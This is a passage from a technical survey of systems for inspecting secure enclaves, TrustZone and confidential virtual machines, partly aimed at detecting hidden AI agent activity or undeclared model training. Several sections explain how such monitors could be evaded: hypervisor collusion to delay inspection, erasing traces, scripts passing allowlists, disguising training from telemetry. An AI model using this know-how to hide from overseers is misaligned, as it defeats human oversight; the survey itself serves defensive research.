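Splitting the job also makes the copy inconsistent, because the enclave's threads run between sessions and change the memory, so the copied pages come from different moments. An early page might contain a pointer to a record that the program moves before the worker reads the record's original page. An intruder that knew about the inspection could avoid being copied by moving its code from a page the worker hadn't yet read to one it had. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the worker could block the enclave's other threads until it has read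 everything. The copy would then be consistent, but the enclave would do no useful work for at least 588 milliseconds.

The formula gives a rough estimate of how long larger programs would take to read. An enclave with 8 gigabytes of memory, which might hold a modest language model, would take nearly three minutes at two pages a session. Zhou and colleagues advise against using SMILE for large-scale reading or continuous monitoring. They recommend it when the owner already suspects a break-in, or when the enclave keeps failing and the developer needs to know why.

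### What SMILE found in tests

The first test imitated a physical attack that flips bits in a running enclave. The team changed a single bit in a comparison instruction, which made the program take the wrong branch. They then used SMILE to copy out all the enclave's code. Its hash didn't match the expected one, and a bit-by-bit comparison showed where the change was.

Another test used saved registers. When something interrupts an enclave thread, the processor saves the thread's registers inside the enclave so it can resume the thread later. SMILE interrupts every active thread, so the saved registers show what each one was doing at that moment. An owner can check that a thread was executing code from the expected region and that its stack was inside the enclave. The saved stack address would reveal one known attack, which moves the stack to outside memory that the attacker controls. Older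 copies of the registers also remain inside the enclave, and a large number of them suggests that somebody outside has been interrupting it repeatedly, as some side-channel attacks do.

The team also attacked their own enclave with return-oriented programming, the technique behind SGX-ROP, then read its stack and found the chain of addresses the attack had placed there. SMILE's worker runs on a different stack, so it neither disturbed this evidence nor was compromised by the attack. But the evidence would have been gone if the attacker had restored the stack before the inspection.

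Another test used SMILE to establish where an enclave was running. An owner who talks to an enclave over an encrypted channel can have SMILE read the channel's secret key from the enclave on the intended machine. If that key matches the owner's, the owner is talking to that enclave rather than a copy elsewhere.

### Who can use SMILE, and whom they must trust

SMILE can inspect an enclave only if the developer and the host cooperate. The developer has to add the extra pages and sign the enclave with a modified tool, and the host has to create the enclave with modified software.

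The owner must also trust the computer's manufacturer, because nobody else can check the code in SMM. Researchers have found exploitable SMM code on several platforms. An attacker who took over the SMM program could approve false results, so the owner might receive a clean copy of a corrupted enclave. The takeover would not further expose the enclave's secrets, because the SMM program never sees the memory in readable form. Zhou and colleagues had to alter the board's firmware and use a hardware debugging interface to install their prototype, so a cloud provider would need the manufacturer's help to offer SMILE.

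The host's operator carries out the inspection but cannot read the contents, because only the owner can decrypt them. This protects customers' data, but it also means that an operator who suspects the owner cannot use SMILE to investigate. An auditor could in principle require the owner to put the auditor's public key in the worker instead. The auditor would then receive the enclave's memory, including any customers' data in it, but would also have to examine the worker's code, which the owner can customise, to make sure that it returned the correct memory.

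Even an honest owner gets only a snapshot of the enclave's memory. Zhou and colleagues point out that a check of the enclave's code can't detect a change that somebody reverses before the session starts. Taking repeated snapshots at random times would make detection more likely but require more pauses.

### Tracing execution from inside the enclave

Attacks that reuse an enclave's own code often end quickly and leave few reliable traces, so Toffalini, Payer and colleagues (2022), in *Designing a Provenance Analysis for SGX Enclaves*, think an owner is unlikely to request a snapshot at the right moment. Their alternative, SgxMonitor, sends a continuous record of the enclave code's activity to a monitoring program in a separate enclave on a different machine. The program compares this record with a model of the enclave's normal behaviour.

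The developer compiles the enclave with a modified compiler, which inserts code that reports function calls, returns, jumps, branches, and each entry to and exit from the enclave. The enclave sends each report before it takes the reported step. If an attacker has replaced a return address, for example, the enclave reports the false address before the processor jumps to it and the attacker gains control.

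The attacker must also be unable to change that report afterwards. SgxMonitor prevents this by using a new key for every report. With A for the report, K for the current key, | for joining two strings and ⊕ for combining them bit by bit, the enclave sends

C = ( A | H1(A | K) ) ⊕ K

and then replaces K with H2(K), where H1 and H2 are hash functions. Nobody can run a hash function backwards, so an attacker who seizes the enclave just after a report finds only the new key and can't forge a replacement for the old message. The host can still block the message, but the monitor will notice the gap and stop trusting the enclave. After that, the attacker controls the code that writes the reports and can invent new ones. SgxMonitor therefore guarantees only that the first hostile step reaches the monitor or goes conspicuously missing.

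The basic model of an SGX enclave has two states, in use and not in use. SgxMonitor extends it to track two data structures that attackers are known to corrupt. One stores a thread's place when it calls a function outside the enclave, and the other stores it when an error occurs. SgxMonitor also maps the steps that each function could legitimately take. It builds most of these maps with symbolic execution, which works through a program using placeholders instead of actual inputs to find the possible paths. When this takes longer than ten minutes, as it did for 14 of the 237 functions in the tests, SgxMonitor switches to a cruder analysis. The maps covered 91.4% to 96.6% of the steps in the code, depending on the program.

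Toffalini and colleagues tested SgxMonitor on SnakeGX, the malware that had taken over a database's enclave without changing its declared functions. SgxMonitor detected both stages of the attack. During installation it received a report of a jump that was not on the map, and when the malware later became active it found an abnormal value in one of the two data structures. The team also built an enclave in which an attacker could make a function return to the wrong function, though still a valid one. SgxMonitor detected that too, because it keeps its own list of where each function should return. None of the ordinary programs caused a false alarm. These results are good, but the set of attacks was small, and the team wrote one of them for the test.

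The median enclave function ran 3.9 times slower, and two functions ran more than 100 times slower. Whole applications were affected less because they spend much of their time outside the enclave. After an initial period of adjustment, processor use rose by under 10% for a DVD player and about 5% for a game. A database handled requests 1.68 times more slowly, though its latency rose by only about 1.25%. The paper's introduction reports an overhead of 1.6% to 10% for whole applications, which is hard to reconcile with the database's slowdown.

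The reports are all the same size and the host can't read them, but it can see when the enclave sends them. If a program checks a password one character at a time, the number of reports could show how many characters were right. Toffalini and colleagues propose adding dummy reports and random delays to the sensitive parts of the code, which would slow those parts down further.

SgxMonitor needs the enclave's source code and assumes that the enclave does something fairly simple. It excludes attacks that corrupt data without changing the path that the program takes. This exclusion matters for AI agents because an agent's instructions and decisions are data, and the program around it may use the same functions to send an invoice as to send stolen files. An agent that took up an undeclared job could therefore follow only paths in SgxMonitor's model of normal behaviour. An undeclared program that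 the owner had compiled into the enclave could do the same, because the model would include its paths.

### Inspecting TrustZone from a higher level

TrustZone is the TEE technology on many Arm-designed processors, which are common in phones and small devices. It divides the machine into a Normal world, which runs Android or Linux and ordinary applications, and a Secure world, which runs a separate operating system and its trusted applications. The Secure world can read the Normal world's memory but not vice versa, so an intruder who takes over the Secure world can observe the rest of the machine while staying hidden from it.

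This is a practical concern, because public databases recorded more than 200 vulnerabilities in TrustZone systems over nearly five years. *PDRIMA* (Mao and Chang, 2025), which proposes a way to check TrustZone software as it runs, notes that most existing defences focus on start-up or on monitoring from the Normal world.

Two of SMILE's designers, Xuhua Ding and Fengwei Zhang, also helped to develop *SCRUTINIZER* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which inspects compromised TrustZone systems from the Root world, a part of the processor that Arm introduced with its Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA). The Root world holds only the Monitor, the machine's most privileged firmware. CCA also adds a Realm world, which holds customers' CVMs. On earlier processors the Monitor's memory belonged to the Secure world, so an intruder in the Secure world could have tampered with an inspector in the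 Monitor. Under CCA the Monitor controls a table that assigns each page of memory to one of the worlds, and the processor checks this table on every access.

SCRUTINIZER reads the Secure world's memory with a small program that runs inside the Secure world on one core. The Monitor could read the memory itself, but it would have to translate and map every page first, and the extra code would make the most privileged software on the machine larger and harder to secure. The Monitor instead marks the program's memory as inaccessible in the table that all the other cores use, and gives the program's core a separate table. The program reuses most of the page tables of the software it inspects, so it can find that software's data without translating each address again.

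SCRUTINIZER can also watch for access to a particular address, which SMILE can't do. The Monitor marks the page containing the address as inaccessible, so any attempt to read, write or execute something on the page causes a fault that passes control to the Monitor. If the access was to a different address on the page, the Monitor lets that one instruction run and sets a performance counter to interrupt the processor immediately afterwards, so that the Monitor can block the page again. If the address matches, the program stays paused while the analyst examines its memory and registers.

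For a fuller record, the Monitor can turn on the processor's tracing hardware, which records the path a program takes through its code. The compromised Secure world could read the usual memory buffer for these traces, so SCRUTINIZER sends them to a buffer on the chip instead. It also stops the Secure world from changing the settings of the counters, interrupts and tracing hardware during an inspection.

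No CCA processor was on sale at the time, so the team measured reading speed on an older Arm board that imitated the new features. It compared the results with how fast software could read its own memory and with NINJA, an earlier inspection system that the team rebuilt because the code wasn't available.

| Kernel memory read | Software reading its own memory | SCRUTINIZER | NINJA |
|---|---|---|---|
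| 4 KB | 1.63 µs | 4.90 µs | 27.90 µs |
| 1 MB | 326.6 µs | 334.2 µs | 7.05 ms |
| 16 MB | 5.46 ms | 5.51 ms | 112.81 ms |

Zhang and colleagues report an average overhead of 1.75%, but that mostly reflects the large reads. Reading a single page took three times as long as normal, because starting and stopping the reading program takes about 5 microseconds regardless of how much it reads. Tracing slowed a set of benchmark programs by less than 0.2%. To measure the overhead of watching an address, the team counted instructions on Arm's simulator and found it was about half that of NINJA. They don't claim that any of these figures represent real CCA processors.

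In one test, the SCRUTINIZER team hid a rootkit, malware that conceals its own presence, in the Secure world's hypervisor and found it by comparing a hash of the hypervisor's code with the expected value. In another, they attacked a trusted application and recovered from its stack the addresses that the attack had planted, much as SMILE had done with an enclave. SCRUTINIZER supplies raw memory, so the semantic gap remains. The team adapted Volatility, a widely used program for analysing memory copies, but left detailed maps of TrustZone's data structures to later work.

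SCRUTINIZER assumes that the hardware works properly, the machine started up correctly, and nobody can break into the Monitor. It adds 942 lines of code to the Monitor's roughly 435,000, so most of the risk lies in firmware that was already there. The inspector is the platform's owner, who proves its identity with a certificate and receives the results encrypted. SCRUTINIZER doesn't need the Secure world's cooperation, so an undeclared program there can't opt out of inspection. It can also read everything else in the Secure world, including other people's secrets.

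By design, SCRUTINIZER doesn't inspect the Realm world, where customers' CVMs run, but CCA also allows code in the Root world to access Realm memory. A customer who rents a CVM on such a machine therefore has to trust that the firmware doesn't contain a similar program that reads Realm memory.

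## Inspecting confidential virtual machines with a protected agent inside

SMILE could read an enclave because its reading code ran inside, where the processor decrypts memory for the enclave's own use. The same idea suits a CVM, which holds a whole operating system that an intruder might break into. The owner installs a monitoring agent, a small program inside the CVM that reads its memory on request and sends the results out. (A monitoring agent runs fixed code and has nothing to do with AI.)

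Owners can already install forensic tools of this kind as ordinary software in the guest, meaning the operating system and programs that run in the CVM, but there they are as exposed to a captured kernel as any antivirus program. Schwarz and Rossow (2024), in *00SEVen*, describe what they believe to be the first system that protects a monitoring agent both from the kernel beside it and from the hypervisor outside. (This is not the Schwarz who worked on SGX-ROP.)

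### Privilege levels inside a CVM

00SEVen relies on virtual machine privilege levels (VMPLs), a feature of AMD's SEV-SNP. A CVM has four, from VMPL0, the most privileged, to VMPL3. They are independent of the usual division between a kernel and ordinary programs, so a single level can hold both. Software at VMPL0 can access all of the CVM's memory and decide which pages the lower levels may read, write or execute. The processor enforces those permissions through the same table of page owners that keeps the hypervisor out.

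Each virtual processor has a separate set of saved registers for every level in use. The hypervisor chooses which set the processor loads next, and therefore which level runs, but it can't read or change the registers. So although VMPL0 has full power over the CVM's memory, it can't control when it runs.

By default, a CVM runs everything at VMPL0. 00SEVen moves the guest down to VMPL1 and puts the monitoring agent at VMPL0, on top of a small AMD module that sets up memory and virtual processors. The guest's kernel loses only two of its usual powers: registering new memory pages with the processor and creating sets of saved registers. The module does both at the kernel's request, mostly during startup. A rootkit that takes over the kernel gets only these reduced powers and can't access the monitoring agent.

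No operating system runs at VMPL0. The monitoring agent, AMD's module and the device drivers total about 13,300 lines of code, few enough for a determined auditor to read. They need roughly 10 megabytes of memory, although AMD's module sets aside 256 megabytes by default.

The owner reaches the monitoring agent over the network, and all the CVM's traffic passes through the hypervisor. 00SEVen therefore gives VMPL0 its own virtual device, and a relay program on the host forwards messages between that device and the owner. The monitoring agent and the owner's client software encrypt these messages end to end. To prove its identity, the monitoring agent creates a new key pair for the connection and puts a hash of the public key in an attestation report. The hardware adds the privilege level that requested the report. An imposter in the guest could get a report for its own key, but that report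 would list its level as VMPL1. The monitoring agent accepts only a client whose certificate the owner has supplied.

### From the owner's query to a process name

For example, to get the names of all the programs running in the CVM, the owner runs a client on their own computer that uses an extended version of LibVMI, a common introspection library.

1. The client connects, checks the attestation report and asks the monitoring agent to pause the guest.
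2. It looks up the address of the first process record in a symbol table for the guest's exact kernel.
3. That address is a virtual one, so the client requests the guest's page tables, level by level, and works out the physical address from them.
4. The client requests the 4-kilobyte page at the physical address. The monitoring agent confirms that the page is not part of its own memory, maps it and sends back a copy.
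5. The client reads the process's name at a known offset in the record, follows the pointer to the next record, and returns to step 3 until it has been through the whole list.
6. The client asks the monitoring agent to resume the guest.

The monitoring agent handles only addresses and bytes. The owner's computer interprets them using its information about how the kernel arranges its records, which keeps the code at VMPL0 short and lets owners reuse scripts written for ordinary virtual machines. The check in step 4 is needed because an intruder controls the guest's page tables and could point them at the monitoring agent's memory. Without the check, an owner trying to repair what looked like a guest record would then corrupt the monitoring agent.

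The client keeps every page it receives, so it doesn't have to request the same one twice. The kernel's system call table, which points to the function that handles each system call, has hundreds of entries side by side, so checking it took only 17 requests, including those for connecting and pausing. Listing every open file took 472 requests because the records are scattered across memory.

### Pausing the guest and trapping changes

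A rootkit that kept running could rearrange its records while the client was following the pointers, so 00SEVen has to stop the guest without trusting the hypervisor. The monitoring agent first asks the hypervisor to stop running all the guest's virtual processors. It then clears one bit in each virtual processor's saved registers, and the physical processor can't run a virtual processor without that bit. The hypervisor can't restart the guest until the agent allows it. If the hypervisor leaves part of the guest running, the agent can't clear the bit there. It keeps trying, and the owner notices that the inspection has stalled.

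Only the inspected CVM stops, and the machine's other customers carry on working. SMILE, by contrast, halted everything on the machine.

An owner may also want to catch a change as it happens. Many rootkits overwrite entries in the system call table, so the owner can have the monitoring agent guard the page that holds it. The monitoring agent removes the guest's write access to that page. When something in the guest tries to write there, the processor hands control to the hypervisor, which should then run the monitoring agent. The monitoring agent keeps the guest paused and alerts the owner, who can inspect the guest before deciding whether to let it resume.

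To resume the guest after a fault, ordinary introspection lifts the page's protection, lets the guest execute one instruction, and restores the protection. This is awkward in a CVM because the hypervisor would receive the signal that the instruction had finished, and could withhold it to keep the page unprotected. 00SEVen instead leaves the protection in place while its monitoring agent performs the write and moves the guest's instruction pointer past it. If the hypervisor skips the agent and returns straight to the guest, the same fault occurs again.

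This protection is slow. One trapped write took 13 microseconds with ordinary introspection and about 740 to 760 microseconds with 00SEVen when the client ran on the same machine. With a remote client it took 1 to 3 milliseconds, or around 45 milliseconds if the hypervisor gave the processor to other work. At 1 millisecond each, a thousand writes a second to a guarded page would take up all of the guest's time. Traps therefore suit pages that almost nothing should write to, such as the one with the system call table, rather than the working memory of a busy program.

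### What 00SEVen found and how long it took

Schwarz and Rossow wrote ten checks, which they call policies, for the places where rootkits usually leave traces, such as the process list, programs with unexplained administrator rights, loaded kernel modules and open files. They ran each check 50 times. With the client on another server in the same local network, the median time per check ranged from 69 to 204 milliseconds. Ordinary local introspection of an unprotected virtual machine took between 68 and 151 milliseconds. The remote checks were 20% slower on average, and most of the difference came from sending requests over the network.

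The monitoring agent accounts for little of this time. With a client on the same machine, it answered an encrypted request for a page in 0.16 milliseconds, so the 17 requests in the shortest checks take less than 3 milliseconds in total. The rest is probably the client's own processing, since ordinary introspection takes about as long. The guest is paused during each check but runs without interference between checks, so an owner who runs a check every second would lose between 7% and 20% of the CVM's working time.

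The team then adapted four published Linux rootkits to the guest's kernel and wrote checks to find them. Sutekh gives ordinary programs administrator rights, Spy records keystrokes, Diamorphine hides files and processes, and Randkit makes the system's random numbers predictable. The checks found all four, in 131 to 282 milliseconds with the remote client. In further tests, traps stopped rootkits as they tried to alter the system call table or register themselves to receive keystrokes. The researchers knew which rootkits they were looking for, but some of the checks are fairly general. One tests whether each entry in the system call table still points into the kernel, which doesn't depend on which rootkit changed the entry.

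Another check is more relevant to hidden agent activity. A cloud provider that can't see inside a CVM may still notice it connecting to a suspicious address and tell the owner. 00SEVen can then search every process's open connections to identify the process responsible. This took 122 milliseconds when done remotely.

The process name may not reveal much about what an AI agent is doing. If a company's invoice-sorting agent starts sending data somewhere it shouldn't, the search might return "python3", the same process that sorts the invoices. The owner would then have to find the text the agent is working on in that process's memory, and nobody has published a map of those structures like those for the Linux kernel. An agent that starts a separate program for its undeclared job is much easier to find.

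### How the hypervisor could delay an inspection

Schwarz and Rossow assume that the intruder in the CVM and the operator of the host are not working together. If they are, the host can help the intruder evade 00SEVen. The owner's request arrives through the hypervisor, which can't read the message but can see that it is for the monitoring agent. The hypervisor also decides when VMPL0 runs, so it can briefly delay the monitoring agent, warn the hostile code, and give that code time to finish its work and erase itself. The lock on the guest's registers doesn't help, because the monitoring agent can only apply it after the hypervisor has stopped the guest.

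The monitoring agent also cannot stop the hypervisor from warning the guest. It could block some of the memory that the guest and hypervisor share, but the hypervisor could still signal by varying when it schedules the guest's processors.

The owner would find a long delay suspicious but would take a short one for ordinary variation in network speed. The conspirators may also leave new traces in memory when they communicate. Traps make collusion a little harder to hide, since they act without any request from the owner that could warn the conspirators. But a colluding hypervisor and guest could get past a trap too, by skipping the blocked instruction and carrying on. The write would not happen, and the owner would not learn of the attempt.

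Without the hypervisor's help, hostile code in the guest could still watch shared pages for signs of an incoming request, though this is a weaker option. The monitoring agent exchanges its encrypted messages with the host through these pages, and privilege levels protect only the CVM's private pages. The hostile code would have to scan the shared pages constantly, which would make it more conspicuous, and Schwarz and Rossow describe ways for an honest hypervisor to keep it from seeing them.

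Only AMD could fix this completely. If VMPL0 could stop and lock the lower levels directly, the hypervisor could not intervene between the pause request and the lock, though it could still delay the owner's incoming message.

### Separating the monitoring agent with the hypervisor's help

In 00SEVen, a flaw in the code at VMPL0 would expose the entire CVM. Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *TETD*, see this risk as a reason to keep security tools out of the top privilege level, since each one adds code there. Their system, designed for Intel TDX, gives the monitoring agent no special privileges. Two of SMILE's designers also worked on TETD.

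TETD uses two things a TDX hypervisor can do to a CVM even though it cannot read the CVM's contents. It can decline to schedule any of the CVM's virtual processors. It can also ask the TDX module to block a range of the CVM's memory addresses, which prevents all code in the CVM from reaching the memory behind them while the block is in place. Intel provided this function so that the hypervisor can safely move or remove pages, but a host can misuse it to watch which pages a CVM accesses.

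The owner builds the monitoring agent into the CVM's image, with its own virtual processor, page tables and block of memory. In what Wang and colleagues call exclusive mode, the monitoring agent stays idle with its memory blocked, so that even a compromised kernel can't change it. When an inspection request comes, the hypervisor pauses the guest's processors, unblocks the monitoring agent's memory and starts its processor. When the monitoring agent finishes, the hypervisor blocks its memory again, makes the processors discard any stored address translations that could bypass the block, and lets the guest resume.

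Blocking would not work if the monitoring agent had to run alongside the guest. TDX keeps a single address table for each CVM, so a block shuts out the monitoring agent along with everyone else. TETD's collaborative mode hides the protected program instead. The hypervisor places it at a random address in a range of 2^51 bytes, most of which is empty. If the program occupies n bytes and the guest has M bytes of memory, one guess by a hostile kernel succeeds with probability

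n / (2^51 − M).

An attacker has about a one-in-a-billion chance of guessing where a 2-megabyte program is in memory. A wrong guess triggers a fault, which the hypervisor detects. It then moves the program to a new random address, so the attacker learns almost nothing from the failed guess. Some processor flaws might let an attacker test addresses without causing a fault. As a defence, Wang and colleagues suggest moving the program more often, which takes 0.9 milliseconds per move at this size.

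Collaborative mode suits long-running jobs, and the team used it to protect a web server's signing key from a compromised kernel. Inspection needs exclusive mode because the guest's memory must not change while it is being inspected.

### TETD's speed and overhead

The team built a monitoring agent called TDReader and deliberately crashed the guest's kernel. TDReader still started and copied out nearly all of the CVM's 2 gigabytes of memory in about 3.1 seconds. At that rate, a CVM with 8 gigabytes would be paused for roughly 12 seconds. 00SEVen would need more than five minutes to fetch the same amount page by page, even with a client on the same machine, so Schwarz and Rossow designed it for selective reading.

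TDReader completed eight checks similar to 00SEVen's in 4.4 to 28.9 milliseconds each. Wang and colleagues calculate that this is 5.5 to 13.6 times faster than 00SEVen, but they took 00SEVen's times from a graph and the two systems ran on different machines, as they acknowledge. It is plausible that TDReader is faster, because it follows the kernel's pointers itself and sends out only the result, while 00SEVen's client has to request each page and wait for it before it can work out which to request next.

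Wang and colleagues report that TETD slows the guest by 0.1% to 6.8%. They measured this with a monitoring agent that did no work, so the figures cover only the time spent waking it and putting it back to sleep. The largest slowdown was on a web server that TETD interrupted 100 times a second. A real inspection takes longer. Listing the processes took 18.5 milliseconds, so doing it once a second would stop the guest for about 2% of the time, and doing it 100 times a second would be impossible. In a separate test of the signing program, with the hypervisor moving it every 5 milliseconds, the guest's memory performance fell by about 9% at peak load, more than the 6.8% maximum reported for TETD overall.

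TETD lacks some of 00SEVen's capabilities. TDReader can't trap writes, and it can't read the guest's processor registers because the TDX module holds them. A hostile kernel can also detect TETD by comparing the number of processors TDX reports with the number the kernel can use. Wang and colleagues note that an attacker who spots the difference might avoid doing anything malicious. TDX's attestation also doesn't distinguish the monitoring agent from the rest of the CVM, whereas an SEV-SNP report includes the privilege level that requested it.

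### What each design must trust

Both designs assume the processor works as its maker claims, and both can withstand an intruder who controls the guest's kernel. They differ in what happens when something else goes wrong.

| What goes wrong | 00SEVen | TETD |
|---|---|---|
| The hypervisor refuses to cooperate | No inspection takes place, and the owner notices | No inspection takes place, and the owner notices |
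| The hypervisor secretly helps hostile code in the guest | The hostile code gains time to erase its traces | The hostile code can reach the monitoring agent and tamper with it |
| An attacker exploits a flaw in the monitoring agent | The attacker controls the whole CVM | The attacker controls the whole CVM if the monitoring agent has kernel rights, and otherwise only the monitoring agent |

In TETD, the hypervisor is responsible for blocking the guest kernel's access to the monitoring agent's memory. If it silently fails to do so, a hostile kernel can rewrite the agent, and the owner may then receive a clean report on a corrupted system. Collusion between the hypervisor and the kernel does less damage in 00SEVen, where the report still describes the guest's memory accurately, but only as it is after the evidence has gone.

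The larger hostile code is, the more warning it needs to erase itself before an inspection. On Wang and colleagues' server, the kernel took 680 microseconds to copy 2 megabytes. At a similar speed, a 20-megabyte program could overwrite itself in about 7 milliseconds, which an owner connecting over the internet would have trouble noticing. An 8-gigabyte language model would take nearly three seconds on one processor core. An AI agent that relies on a model elsewhere has only its small program and its notes to erase, so it could hide more easily than one that keeps its model in the virtual machine.

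Wang and colleagues argue that a cloud provider has little reason to cheat, because TDX still stops the hypervisor from reading the CVM's memory. This argument is persuasive for a provider that wants to steal data, but it doesn't cover one that wants activity in the CVM to stay hidden. They describe detecting a misbehaving hypervisor as an open problem and suggest that the TDX module could log the hypervisor's memory requests so that someone can check them later.

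Wang and colleagues also claim that TETD allows larger and more complex monitoring agents, because the CVM's security doesn't depend on them. This is true of agents with the rights of an ordinary program. But TDReader has kernel rights, which it needs to read the kernel's memory, and by their own analysis a flaw in such an agent would endanger the whole CVM. TETD's advantage for inspection is therefore smaller than the general argument suggests.

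Researchers also disagree about runtime overhead. Wang and colleagues say that privilege levels impose a permanent overhead, while Schwarz and Rossow say that 00SEVen adds none to the guest when no inspection is under way. Veil, which also moves the guest down from VMPL0, provides some evidence, as its designers found no noticeable slowdown in normal use.

Both approaches may also work on other processors. Newer versions of TDX can divide a CVM into as many as four nested virtual machines, and Schwarz and Rossow expect that an equivalent of 00SEVen could use these instead of AMD's privilege levels. Wang and colleagues think TETD could move to Arm's CVMs with changes to Arm's management software. They also suggest combining the two approaches.

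### Keeping records and checking programs before they run

Snapshots miss anything that has already left memory, so some designers use the top privilege level to preserve evidence or to stop unapproved code from starting. *A Protected Services Framework for Confidential Virtual Machines* (Ahmad, Ou and colleagues, 2023) presents Veil, which uses a small security monitor at VMPL0 to protect the kernel's code from alteration, shield sensitive programs from the kernel, and keep the system's logs where the kernel can't change them. Veil doesn't read the guest's memory for an owner.

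Veil's protected log is its most useful part for an inspector. The kernel can add entries but can't revise them, so an intruder who later takes over the kernel can't remove the record of how they got in, though they can stop the kernel from adding more. The kind of collusive delay that undermines 00SEVen would not remove earlier entries either. Programs that used one of Veil's protected services ran 2% to 64% slower.

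Mao and Chang's earlier PDRIMA checked TrustZone software. Their *PS-UIE* (2026) puts a monitor at VMPL0 that approves programs before they run. When the guest is about to make a program file or shared library executable, the monitor compares the file's hash with a list of permitted hashes and allows or refuses it. The monitor also keeps a tamper-evident log, which an outside verifier can replay to see what has run since launch. This covers much of what attestation misses after launch.

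Checking programs against a list of allowed ones would catch an AI agent that downloaded and started an unlisted program. It would probably miss an agent that wrote and ran a script, because the program that runs scripts is likely to be on the list already and treats the script as data. An owner could leave such programs off the list, but many AI agents write and run scripts as part of their normal work.

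### Monitoring without special privilege levels

Nono and Kourai (2025) object in *Secure Monitoring of Confidential VMs with Isolated Agents* that 00SEVen depends too heavily on the hypervisor to run the monitoring agent and is tied to AMD's hardware. In their system, SEVmonitor, the monitoring agent runs inside the CVM, but the owner confines the guest's ordinary software to a separate environment there. The software that analyses the results runs in a second CVM, so the host can't read them there either.

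It would be hard for the hypervisor to delay this monitoring agent without also stopping the rest of the CVM, because the CVM does its own scheduling. This narrows the collusion gap but doesn't close it. The analysis software's requests still travel through a network or shared memory that the hypervisor manages, so the hypervisor could warn hostile code when a request arrives.

SEVmonitor offers two forms of confinement. The one with less overhead is a container, which separates programs but leaves them sharing one kernel. The monitoring agent sits in that kernel, so an intruder who takes over the kernel defeats the agent. The stronger form is a virtual machine nested inside the CVM, with the agent in the small hypervisor that runs it. Network speed fell by 3.8% with a container, 24% with a nested virtual machine on a standard hypervisor, and 8.9% or 11% with the two lighter hypervisors the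 team recommends. The team ran the nested tests without memory encryption on the inspected machine, so the slowdown in a real CVM may differ.

Reading memory through a monitoring agent is also slow when each pointer requires a new request. Uesugi and Kourai's *Secure and Efficient Monitoring of Confidential VMs Using Programmable Read-ahead with eBPF* describes eBPFmonitor, a 2026 successor to SEVmonitor that reduces the number of requests. It sends a small program into the guest's kernel, where the program follows the pointers and returns everything in one batch. eBPF is the Linux feature that runs such programs, after the kernel checks them for illegal instructions and endless loops.

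This method is faster because an inspector needs only a small part of each record. In the test kernel, a process record takes up 9,798 bytes, and the check used 28 of them. Listing 120 processes this way was 7 times faster than fetching pages on request, and listing network connections was about 3 times faster. Both were still slower than reading the memory of an unprotected virtual machine directly, by 12 times for processes and 3.2 times for connections.

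To get this speed, the owner has to trust the guest's kernel. eBPFmonitor assumes that intruders can't break out of the container, so it can find a rogue program inside the container but can't reliably detect a kernel rootkit like the four that 00SEVen detected. Uesugi and Kourai propose moving the monitoring agent to VMPL0, so the owner would no longer have to trust the kernel. If that works, it would combine most of 00SEVen's protection with fewer requests and shorter pauses.

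### Who receives the results

All of these systems are designed for an owner who fears an intruder, and they offer very little to a host that suspects the owner. 00SEVen's monitoring agent answers only a client with the owner's certificate, and SEVmonitor sends its results to another of the owner's CVMs. TETD's hypervisor stops the guest, wakes the monitoring agent and passes on its report. But TDReader encrypts the report for the owner, so the host learns nothing about what the monitoring agent found.

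An owner with something to hide can leave the monitoring agent out or alter it. An outside auditor could guard against this if the owner agreed to inspection in advance, perhaps because a cloud provider required it for hosting. With 00SEVen, the auditor would check the VMPL0 code against the attestation report and have the monitoring agent accept the auditor's certificate. The owner's own software would then run one privilege level below the agent, as an intruder's would, and be unable to interfere with it. This is much stronger than the accounting firm's monitor, which any program with control of the kernel could deceive. As with SMILE, though, the auditor would also see any customers' data in memory.

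The auditor would also have to worry about the hypervisor. Both 00SEVen and TETD assume that it doesn't cooperate with the code under inspection. That is reasonable when a criminal has broken into a bank's CVM on a rented server, but much less so when a company runs its AI agents in its own data centre, because the party with something to hide then also controls the hypervisor.

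## What a cloud host can observe of a confidential virtual machine without its help

Even if the customer has installed no monitoring agent, the host runs the CVM and can record the resources it supplies to it. The host can also use side channels to follow the CVM's memory accesses in much finer detail.

### Records of the resources a CVM uses

The host can use ordinary management tools to measure how much processor time, memory, network capacity, disk space and electricity a CVM uses. The table shows what the host could infer from each measurement about an undeclared workload. These are inferences rather than test results, and each sign also has an innocent explanation.

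| Record | Possible sign of undeclared work | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Processor time | Heavy load when the declared service has no requests | A backup, an update or a backlog |
| Memory size | Much more memory than the declared program needs | A large cache, or a cautious owner |
| Network destinations and volumes | Regular exchanges with a company that sells access to AI models | The declared program uses a model too |
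| Disk traffic | One long read of several gigabytes, as when a program loads a language model | The program is loading a database |
| Power | A graphics processor near its limit for days | Heavy demand from customers |

The records are more useful in combination. Suppose the accounting firm's CVM receives 40 invoices in the afternoon and works on them for ten minutes. At night it receives nothing, but its processors run for three hours and it uploads 2 gigabytes to an address it has never contacted before. This doesn't prove hidden activity, but the host could ask the firm what the CVM was doing that night.

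Memory size is most useful for ruling things out. A language model with 8 billion parameters takes up 16 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, or 4 gigabytes if the owner compresses it to half a byte per parameter. A CVM with 2 gigabytes of memory and no graphics processor can't be running that model. It could still run an agent that sends its questions to a model elsewhere, and then the network record matters most. The host would see the address of the model's provider, or only a relay's address if the owner routed the traffic through one.

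### Telling AI training from other work by a GPU's power and load

Graphics processors (GPUs) do most of the heavy computation in AI. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) tested whether a monitor could tell from GPUs' resource use when somebody was training a model, rather than using a finished one or doing something unrelated to AI. The monitor took nine readings from NVIDIA's management software once a second, including power, temperature, memory use and the traffic between the GPU and the rest of the machine. It had no access to the model, the data or the code.

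The study covered 867 training jobs, 352 jobs that used finished models, and 185 others such as cryptocurrency mining and video rendering, on nine types of GPU. Its classifier labelled 98.2% of the samples correctly. It detected 98.9% of the training samples and wrongly flagged 3.1% of the others as training. Training is hard to hide from readings like these because the step in which a model learns from an example takes about twice as much computation as the step in which it produces an answer, and the extra computation uses energy.

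False alarms would still be a problem in a real data centre, where undeclared training is presumably rare. If 100 jobs in 10,000 were undeclared training, the classifier would catch about 99 of them and wrongly flag about 303 of the other 9,900, so about three in four alarms would be false.

Rahman and Tajdari also tried to defeat their own monitor by disguising training as other work. Its average accuracy was 95.2% on kinds of disguise it had not seen before, and 92.2% when they included disguises designed by someone who had studied earlier versions of the classifier. On the hardest cases, accuracy ranged from 43%, which is below chance, to 87%. Accuracy also depended on the type of hardware. A classifier trained on one data-centre GPU was consistently more than 90% accurate on another, but one trained on a consumer GPU often got fewer than half of the data-centre samples right.

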